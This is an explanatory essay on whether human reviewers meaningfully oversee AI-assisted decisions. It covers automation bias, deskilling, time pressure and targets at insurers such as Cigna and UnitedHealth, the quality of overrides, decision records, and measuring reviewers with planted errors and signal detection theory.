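Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, while the others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats brought no statistically significant improvement.

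Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses don't really support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases if they saw the reasoning and 30.6 per cent if they saw the standard output. Part of the advantage of seeing the reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong.

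The list of alternatives misled radiologists the most. When the explanation was wrong, they agreed with the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list in 80 per cent of cases. In ordinary clinical practice, such a list is meant to keep them open to other possibilities. Biased answers also greatly reduced the benefit to physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, and additional reasoning didn't restore it.

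Displays of uncertainty look more promising if the estimate comes from outside the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases. In three of the cases, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the rating. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

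The trial can't show which cues helped. Other models may also be better at catching errors planted by a researcher than errors they would make themselves. But the approach gives the physician a cue they would otherwise lack, and a red light on one case is easier to notice and interpret than a long explanation.

Showing source evidence should help for a similar reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is hard to verify. A loan officer can check a summary against a highlighted line in a bank statement within seconds, but she has nothing to check a bare score against. None of the trials described here varied how easily people could check the sources, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

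Information about known failure patterns is probably more useful than a general accuracy figure. A doctor who is told that a system is 96 per cent accurate has no reason to doubt one output more than another, and in the heart-sound experiment this information may have led people to doubt themselves. A radiologist who is warned that the head-CT system often misses small bleeds knows where to look. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, some participants received descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them. But the combined results differed so much between hotel reviews and birds that such descriptions can't be enough on their own.

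People also need to learn whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

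This could explain why explanations often help less than expected. Someone who never learns the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

Feedback is also easier to provide in radiology, where a later scan or operation often reveals a mistake, than in recruitment, where employers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. The HR and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about the lack of feedback and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which an employer could do even when the right answer for each candidate is unknown.

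### Loss of skill

Some clinical evidence now supports Bainbridge's worry that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

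The study wasn't randomised, and it compared different patients before and after AI was introduced. Something else could have changed at the centres, such as which patients had a colonoscopy without AI once it was available. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when no system was marking suspicious areas, and Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on doctors' behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor could recover her attention faster than a lost skill.

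The replies didn't resolve the question. A letter from the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov cites research on automation bias. That research mainly concerns people who can see a system's output, so it would explain the Polish result only if habits formed with AI carried over to work without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that it matters if doctors put less effort into their own decisions, even though AI still finds more cancers overall, because an unsupervised system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. Endoscopists who studied longer-term use of AI have reported that detection had not declined and that they found no evidence of deskilling.

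Even a temporary loss of skill would be a problem for oversight, because doctors have to work without the system when it fails or when someone suspends it, and they need their own judgement to recognise that it is failing. Schlicker and colleagues think that asking doctors for an independent assessment first may help preserve their skills, although it takes extra time. Their experiment lasted a single session and couldn't test this, but preserving skills is a better reason for cognitive forcing than the hope of catching errors immediately.

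### When people do correct the AI

Professionals catch a fair number of errors in these experiments. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did not follow about 70 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it showed them a single diagnosis, with or without reasoning. Participants in the heart-sound experiment were more accurate than the system in every block after the first. In the bird experiment, people who were already better than the AI used its advice to improve further.

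The experiments may also underestimate professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only information that the professionals could also see, and the heart-sound participants had no patient in front of them. In ordinary work, a doctor can ask about symptoms and a recruiter can call a former employer. The interviewed professionals believed that their strength lay in assessing a person's particular situation, which they could not demonstrate in the experiment.

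The German bank adviser who learned about the severance pay was in this position. He knew a fact that the form had left out, so he didn't need to understand the scoring model or detect a pattern in its errors. Such corrections depend on contact with the applicant. If a bank gives a reviewer only the data that its system has already processed, and the system assesses those data better than she does, the bank has little reason to expect her to notice when the system is wrong.

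## How do time, targets and authority affect whether people disagree with the AI?

A reviewer who suspects the system is wrong may still approve its output, because agreeing usually takes one click, while disagreeing takes time, may require a written justification, and can lead to questions from a manager. Employers set most of these conditions, so the same loan officer might correct a wrong output at one bank and approve it at another.

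### Sixty-three seconds per case

Suppose a caseworker has to approve 400 AI-prepared benefit decisions in a seven-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 63 seconds for each case. If a proper check, in which she opens the file and compares the system's summary with the documents, takes five minutes, she can check 84 cases and would have to approve the other 316 unread. Checking all 400 in a day would take nearly five caseworkers.

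She could also skim everything and check only the cases that look odd. At 20 seconds per case, skimming takes 133 minutes and leaves time for 57 proper checks. This is sensible if errors are visible at a glance. It would not have helped the man with the severance pay, whose file looked like that of any other applicant without income.

Paperwork that applies only to overrides makes the problem worse. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a case, override the system and write a justification. Ten overrides take 100 minutes, which leaves 49 seconds for each of the other 390 cases. Each error she corrects leaves less time for the other cases and makes her look slower than a colleague who corrects none.

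Employers have good reason to ask reviewers to justify overriding the AI, since applicants may need the explanation and overrides can be wrong. But they could count the extra time towards the reviewer's caseload, or also ask for brief reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agrees with the AI, so that agreeing isn't a sure way to avoid the paperwork.

### Cigna's batch refusals

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly spent far less than 63 seconds on each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna lists the illnesses for which it accepts certain tests and treatments. The software flags bills that don't match the list, and a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs the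 refusal. Former employees said that medical directors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in this period. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, so anyone who stopped to open a file would have looked slower.

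The savings also depended on speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. That is about $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

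Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test, which confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor had an individual case to consider and still got it wrong, so more time would not have been enough.

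Cigna disputes much of this account. It denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes and is neither AI nor an algorithm. It added that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that most patients have no additional costs. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's statement that the tool covers about 50 common, low-cost services. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing.

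Cigna's doctors were in the same position as someone who approves a machine-learning system's output, even though Cigna may well be right that PxDx is not AI. Cigna also has a point that comparing two codes takes very little time. But the letters told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, and medical necessity can depend on symptoms and history that the codes leave out. The published figures count only refusals, so they don't show how often a medical director declined to sign a refusal.

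Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not interpret this promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also remarked that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

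At that stage the court had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it made no finding about how long the doctors actually spent. It dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx, so those three could not sue over its use. The other plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

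### A one per cent target

A target can discourage disagreement even when staff have enough time to form an opinion. nH Predict, the program at the centre of the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealth, estimates how many days of nursing-home care a patient will need by comparing her with a database of six million others. In a 2023 investigation for the health news site STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman found that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, had set its case managers a target for staying close to the estimates.

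Case managers speak to patients, assemble their records and run the program. They then either press for more days or recommend ending payment, and a physician at naviHealth makes the final decision. In 2022, case managers were supposed to keep their patients' days in nursing homes within 3 per cent of the program's estimates. In 2023, naviHealth tightened the target to less than 1 per cent.

The target applied to the total length of stay of all of a case manager's patients. If the program allotted ten patients 100 days, they could stay for a total of 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five more days, the case manager would meet her target only if the other nine left a total of four days early. Some patients do leave early, because they return to hospital or choose to recover at home, and the 2023 target counted these short stays. So a case manager could disagree with the program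 about any one patient, but each extra day left fewer for others who might need them.

A 1 per cent margin might be reasonable for the whole company. If the program were right on average, estimates that were too long and too short would largely cancel out over many thousands of patients. They would not reliably cancel out over one case manager's caseload. The case manager Ross and Herman watched at work had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week.

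The case managers knew the patients but lacked the authority to approve more care. The physicians who could approve it relied on records that the case managers assembled. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, told angry relatives that she was just a messenger. She and two other former case managers said that naviHealth refused most of their requests for longer stays. The company dismissed Lynch in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she attributed to her caseload.

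UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. The company said medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's coverage criteria. It said the target was one of several measures, relied on company-wide data, and did not apply to an individual patient's care. If a case manager missed the target, the company said, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons. UnitedHealth also told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that the lawsuit had no merit.

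The evidence for the pressure comes from internal documents and three former employees, two of them anonymous. The target did not fully determine how long patients stayed, since one document showed case managers exceeding it in the summer of 2023. But the company's own description is enough to explain why a case manager might go along with the program. If longer stays make supervisors look more closely at her work, she has a reason to avoid them even if nobody would punish her.

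Federal figures also raise doubts about naviHealth's refusals, although they concern a different decision. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth refused 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

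People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all its refusals that were wrong may be lower than 97 per cent. Across all the insurers in the review, patients and their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals. About 17 per cent of all refusals were therefore overturned on appeal, and nobody knows how many of the others should have been. A widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" has the same weakness. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (HEALTH CARE un-covered) traces the claim to the Lokken complaint, which bases it on the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

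In February 2025, the court in Minnesota allowed the plaintiffs to pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would decide coverage. After the March 2026 order to hand over documents, the case moved towards a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action. According to the same newsletter, which is critical of insurers, recent filings up to October 2026 were mostly routine. No court has decided whether nH Predict or the staff determined coverage.

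### Fear of blame in Polish job centres

The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study described how professionals who wrongly follow the system can point to its recommendation, while those who wrongly override it are on record as having made the mistake themselves. Fear of blame can therefore tempt reviewers to agree with the system even when they have good reason to doubt its output and full authority to change it.

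Dan Leiva, an AI consultant, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that the person responsible must be able to say "I think it's wrong" without a penalty, because otherwise no one will intervene. Evidence from the Polish job centres gives this opinion some support. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that advisers changed the algorithm's category for a job seeker in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

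A low override rate alone proves little, because a very accurate system would need few corrections. In Poland, however, the workloads and pressure from managers that the EDPS described could also explain the low rate. The algorithm also relied on a small set of data and interview answers, so advisers who knew their job seekers well seem unlikely to have agreed with it more than 99 per cent of the time.

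Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. The ruling concerned the rules for collecting the data, which were in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. It did not require Poland to give advisers more time or protect them when they disagreed, so another agency could have complied with it and still given advisers too little time and protection to disagree.

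### Reviewing as a job

Oversight can also fail because the job is dull and low-status. Fern Halper, an industry analyst interviewed by TechTarget, distinguishes people who take part in the reasoning from those who look over outputs and click to approve them. Many professionals trained to do the reasoning but now look over and approve outputs instead. Employers that treat review as a minor task to fit in between others also signal to staff that they expect little effort.

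Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied what this work is like for people who used to do the task themselves. They held workshops with four groups of three people, all of whom had experience of grading. Two groups were computer science students and two were mainly doctoral students in psychology. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to look for errors in an OpenAI model's grading of 82 student answers, then discussed how they had worked and what they needed. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

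Participants had twenty minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's. They soon realised they couldn't finish this way, and described feeling frustrated, useless or bored. Some attributed this to the material, which looked like the exams they usually graded, and to not knowing what overseeing was supposed to involve. One participant focused on students the AI system might have failed unfairly, and had a more positive experience than the others in the group.

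Faas and colleagues interpreted these results with SMART, a model of work design that describes good work as stimulating, supportive of mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They derived 12 points for designers to consider:

| Aspect of work | Points to consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills, a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students just below the pass mark |
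| Mastery | Understanding the AI system, understanding one's role, feedback | Figures that show how an intervention changed the results |
| Autonomous | Freedom over when to check and how | Sorting answers and saving some for later |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with affected people and with the AI system | Sharing unusual answers with other graders |
| Tolerable | A manageable workload, clearly separated tasks | Asking the AI system to re-evaluate an answer instead of regrading it by hand |

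Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting individual answers so that users would not feel drawn into regrading everything. This suits a job in which people look for patterns in the system's errors, but it would be a bad choice for a benefit office that promises each applicant an individual human decision. Faas and colleagues acknowledge other trade-offs. For example, some participants wanted an AI system that looked human and could talk with them, which might make the work more pleasant but also bias their judgement.

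The participants were young, had hardly used AI for grading, and did the task for only 20 minutes, so the study can't show how reviewers feel after a year. It also didn't test whether the interfaces the participants designed help people find more errors. Some groups liked the idea of checking the easiest or most fun answers, which may not be where the system makes mistakes. The more useful lesson for employers is that experienced people who are given outputs and told to oversee them may spend their time repeating the system's work. An employer should tell them which errors to look for and how many cases to check.

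### What happens when professionals override

Removing every obstacle to disagreement would not necessarily improve decisions. If a system is right in 98 per cent of 400 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it 8 times, so a reviewer who overrides it 40 times has changed at least 32 correct decisions. When reviewers are free to override the system, similar people may also receive different outcomes depending on who reads their file.

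The best-known evidence comes from American courts, where judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so they developed statistical methods to deal with the missing outcomes. They found 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

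The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and overreacted less to striking events. An average for all judges would hide this difference. Banning overrides would prevent these judges from correcting the algorithm, but encouraging all judges to override it more often would probably make a court's decisions worse.

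Discretion can also bring back discrimination. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied Kentucky, where the recommended default for defendants at low or moderate risk was release without money bail. Judges were more likely to depart from this default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same score.

Results from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging. Staff there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores the fault affected. *How Child Welfare Workers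 Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions and found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 if staff had always followed the algorithm. The staff's effect on accuracy was less clear.

The difference between the judges and the screeners may partly come from what they knew. Screeners had the caller's account and could look up a family's records, so they often had information to check the score against. Successful judges also seem to have relied on relevant additional information. The studies measure different outcomes in different institutions, though, so this explanation is only plausible.

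Instead of limiting the number of overrides, a bank or benefit office could ask the reviewer to name the fact that the system missed or misread, such as a severance payment. She could enter it in a short field and correct the case quickly, but a vague feeling about the applicant would not be enough. She would still need time to find such facts. With 63 seconds per case, she would mostly have to rely on a vague feeling or agree with the system.

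## What should be recorded, and how can an organisation tell whether oversight works?

If a bank asks its loan officer to name the fact the system missed, it has to keep her answer and enough of the case for someone else to check it. Brännström and colleagues expect the same in recruitment, where an appeals assessor must be able to reconstruct the basis of the original decision. Good records also help a bank find out whether its reviewers improve decisions, but it needs tests as well.

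### A record of the severance case

Suppose the officer telephones the man with the severance pay before she sends the refusal, and the bank approves his loan after all. A usable record of his case might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Form of 3 March 2026: income €0, expenses €1,900 a month. Account history for 12 months. Credit agency score of the same day | System |
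| Version and settings | Scoring rules 4.2, red light below 50 points. Language model for summaries, release of 12 January | System |
| Output as shown | Red light, 38 points. "Applicant has no income." Suggested action: refuse | System |
| What the officer opened | Summary, 50 seconds. Account history, 4 minutes. Factors behind the score, not opened | System |
| Action | 10:31: held the refusal. 10:52: opened the manual route | System |
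| Reasons | "Customer told me by phone that he has €30,000 in severance pay. His pension starts in January 2027. Employer's letter confirms the sum. The form has no field for this." | Officer |
| Escalation | 10:55: sent to a risk analyst, who approved the loan on 5 March. Missing field reported to the credit department | System and officer |

The bank has to store the data as they stood on that day, because the man's account and credit score will change. It also has to store the settings, because they can change too. If the bank lowers the threshold for a red light to 35 points in April and the file doesn't show the old threshold, someone who reads it in June will wonder why 38 points led to a suggested refusal.

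Text from a language model needs more careful recording. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, point out that a model's performance can change between releases, so hospitals must record the version. The same model may also answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. Running the model again in June might not reproduce the sentence "Applicant has no income", so the bank has to keep the sentence itself.

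Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommend recording each use of a system, including its inputs and outputs, what users saw, versions, times and any unusual events. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedures. For example, an officer may not have read the account history even though the manual requires it.

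Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records allow other people to assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly ask whether a public body decided properly, for example by considering all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and not whether they themselves would have reached the same result. A reviewer can often check this by looking at which data people chose for a model and what they did with its output, without understanding how the model works internally.

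The framework covers 12 steps in four stages: commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them. The sample record belongs to the decision-making stage, so it can show that the loan form had no field for severance pay but not why. If the bank kept minutes of the meeting where it decided which customers the form should serve, they may contain the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when people don't think to record such choices.

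### Automatic logs and written reasons

The system logs most of the sample record automatically, but the officer has to write the reasons herself. An investigator can learn different things from the logged entries and the written reasons.

Logs are better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If the officer never opened the account history, she can't have relied on it, unless she saw a copy elsewhere. If she had it open for four minutes, she may have been studying it or talking on the phone about another customer. Very short times are more conclusive, because nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal.

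Compulsory checkpoints have the same weakness. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated an AI system for literature reviews that requires researchers to pass a checkpoint before accepting its output. The 63 participants rated it easy to use, but the study concludes that such ratings are not evidence of well-calibrated oversight. A log entry showing that someone passed the checkpoint is not evidence of it either.

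Written reasons can identify the fact that the officer relied on, such as the €30,000, and a later reader can check it against the employer's letter. But the reasons can't prove that this fact changed her mind, since she may have decided by instinct and looked for a justification afterwards. A note such as "reviewed and agreed with recommendation" is even weaker because it contains nothing to check.

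An investigator can often learn more by comparing the two than by reading either alone. If the officer cited a document she never opened, or added her reasons only after the customer complained, the investigator knows what to ask her. Brännström and colleagues note that formal logging makes it possible to follow statistics on both the people and the tool across many cases. These statistics could reveal problems that individuals miss, such as the failing system in the heart-sound experiment.

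Recorded reasons lose much of their value if the AI system writes them, because the draft may only restate the system's output in more convincing words. An officer with 63 seconds per case will still welcome a drafted justification. Koliou and colleagues warn that a persuasive account of a model's reasoning is not evidence that its answer is correct. For clinical explanations, they prefer a brief rationale tied to approved sources.

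Asking a model to check its own answer is no substitute for a human check. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of ten language models on written medical cases. When researchers asked "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information, accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. To keep the officer's contribution visible, a bank could ask her to enter the deciding fact before any draft appears, and store the draft next to her final text.

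### The costs of keeping records

A log of which files an officer opened, and for how long, becomes worse evidence of how she reviews if her manager also uses it to reward her. If the manager rewards speed, as Cigna's monthly scorecards may have done, she has a reason to stop opening files. If the manager rewards thoroughness, she can leave files open while she does something else.

Customers in the files also have an interest in privacy. Cobbe and colleagues warn that extensive records can reveal a great deal about people if someone wrongly discloses them, and may attract the interest of law enforcement agencies. They recommend access controls, encryption and a log of who has looked at the records. A bank could also use individual officers' reading times only to investigate a particular complaint or error, and give managers only figures for the whole team.

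Written reasons have a different drawback, which is that staff who expect others to use their words against them tend to write defensively. An officer may copy in a paragraph stating that she has considered all relevant circumstances, which is of no use to the customer or an appeals assessor. She may also leave out her doubts, although a note that she was unsure about the employer's letter would help the next person who reads the file. Asking for one deciding fact, and treating recorded doubts as normal, would remove some of the incentive to write defensively.

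Cobbe and colleagues want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible, and relevant to the people who will need them. Recording everything would require more storage and, they think, could leave reviewers with too much material to use.

Di Palma and colleagues propose a test for deciding which AI contributions patients should be told about, and it works for records too. AI influence is material if a clinician uses the output as a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising an option, or for deciding how urgent care is. A risk estimate that changes the recommended treatment meets this test, but a spelling aid normally would not. By the same standard, the bank needs a full record of the red light but not of the software that laid out the letter.

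### Two reviewers who override equally often

Organisations can easily calculate an override rate from their logs, but the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers exercise independent judgement. The Polish job centres are one example, and VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, is another. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which the EDPS says raises questions about how independent their judgement was.

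Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers, Adler and Brandt, each go through all 1,000 cases and override 50, so both follow the system 95 per cent of the time. Each override reverses the answer, so it corrects the decision if the recommendation was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| | Adler | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
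| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 45 + 45 = 90 |
| Hit rate (H) | 80% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 1.05% | 4.74% |
| d′ | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The system alone would have left 50 wrong decisions. Adler reduces them to 20, while Brandt raises them to 90.

An organisation needs both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that someone who rejects everything would look like a perfect detector if judged by the hit rate alone. Here, such a reviewer would catch all 50 errors but make 950 wrong decisions by overriding right recommendations.

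Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of how well a person tells wrong recommendations from right ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Adler's d′ is 0.84 − (−2.31), or 3.15. Brandt's is −1.28 − (−1.67), or 0.39. A person who overrides at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of zero.

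Each of these values has a standard error of about 0.25, by the usual approximation. The difference between Adler and Brandt is much too large to be due to chance, but Brandt's result is consistent with overriding at random.

A reviewer can have a respectable d′ and still add more errors than they correct. Someone who overrides 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 48 of the 950 right ones has a d′ of about 1.9, but leaves 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 for the system alone. This can happen even with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when the system is rarely wrong, because there are so many right recommendations to override. An organisation should therefore look at the number of wrong decisions as well as d′, and count the two kinds of error separately if one is much worse than the other, such as a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary scan.

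### Errors planted on purpose

In practice, the bank would not have a list of the system's 50 errors, but it could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of cases. The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review individually, but warns that reviewers then find errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection. It recommends larger samples where the risk is high or the system is uncertain.

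Sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare errors. Adler let 950 recommendations stand, and ten of them were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one error. A sample of 100 from Brandt's cases would contain about five. Re-examining only the cases they overrode would reveal none of these errors.

The alternative is to plant known errors among the ordinary cases and see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimated hit rate is 60 per cent. The uncertainty from sampling, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

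1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points in either direction. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 46 or as high as 74 per cent. With 200 planted errors and the same result, the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines project images of weapons and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer (screener) reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million such images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners detected fewer than 90 per cent of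 them on average.

A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for a first indication. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. A loan officer who handles 40 files a day, 3 per cent of them planted, would reach 100 planted files in about four months and 390 in about a year and a half. A bank can therefore assess its team's performance long before it can fairly judge one officer.

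The airport scores also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is reassuring because screeners in earlier research found about a third of projected threat images unrealistic. It is less clear whether the result carries over to loan files, where an invented applicant may be easier to recognise as fake than a projected knife.

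Planted errors test only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, as Gan and Gan note. If the bank plants files with wrong sums, it learns only whether officers check sums. The severance case would need something more like a covert test, with an invented applicant who mentions his severance pay only if the officer calls him. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a related exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

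To estimate false alarms, the bank also has to include cases that experts have confirmed as correct. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ in their example. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and most of the uncertainty comes from them.

Planting errors can also change how people work. Research on visual search shows that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports plant images partly to make threats less rare. If the bank plants errors only in March, its officers may do better in March than in the rest of the year, so it should spread a small number over all 12 months. The bank also needs a dependable way to withdraw invented files before anyone acts on them. At the airport, the system immediately alerts the screener that the threat was not real,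 and she has to inspect the bag again without the planted image.

### Person alone, AI alone, both together

Even with a good hit rate, an organisation has to compare how the person alone, the AI alone and both together perform on the same or similar cases to tell whether it has combined people and AI sensibly.

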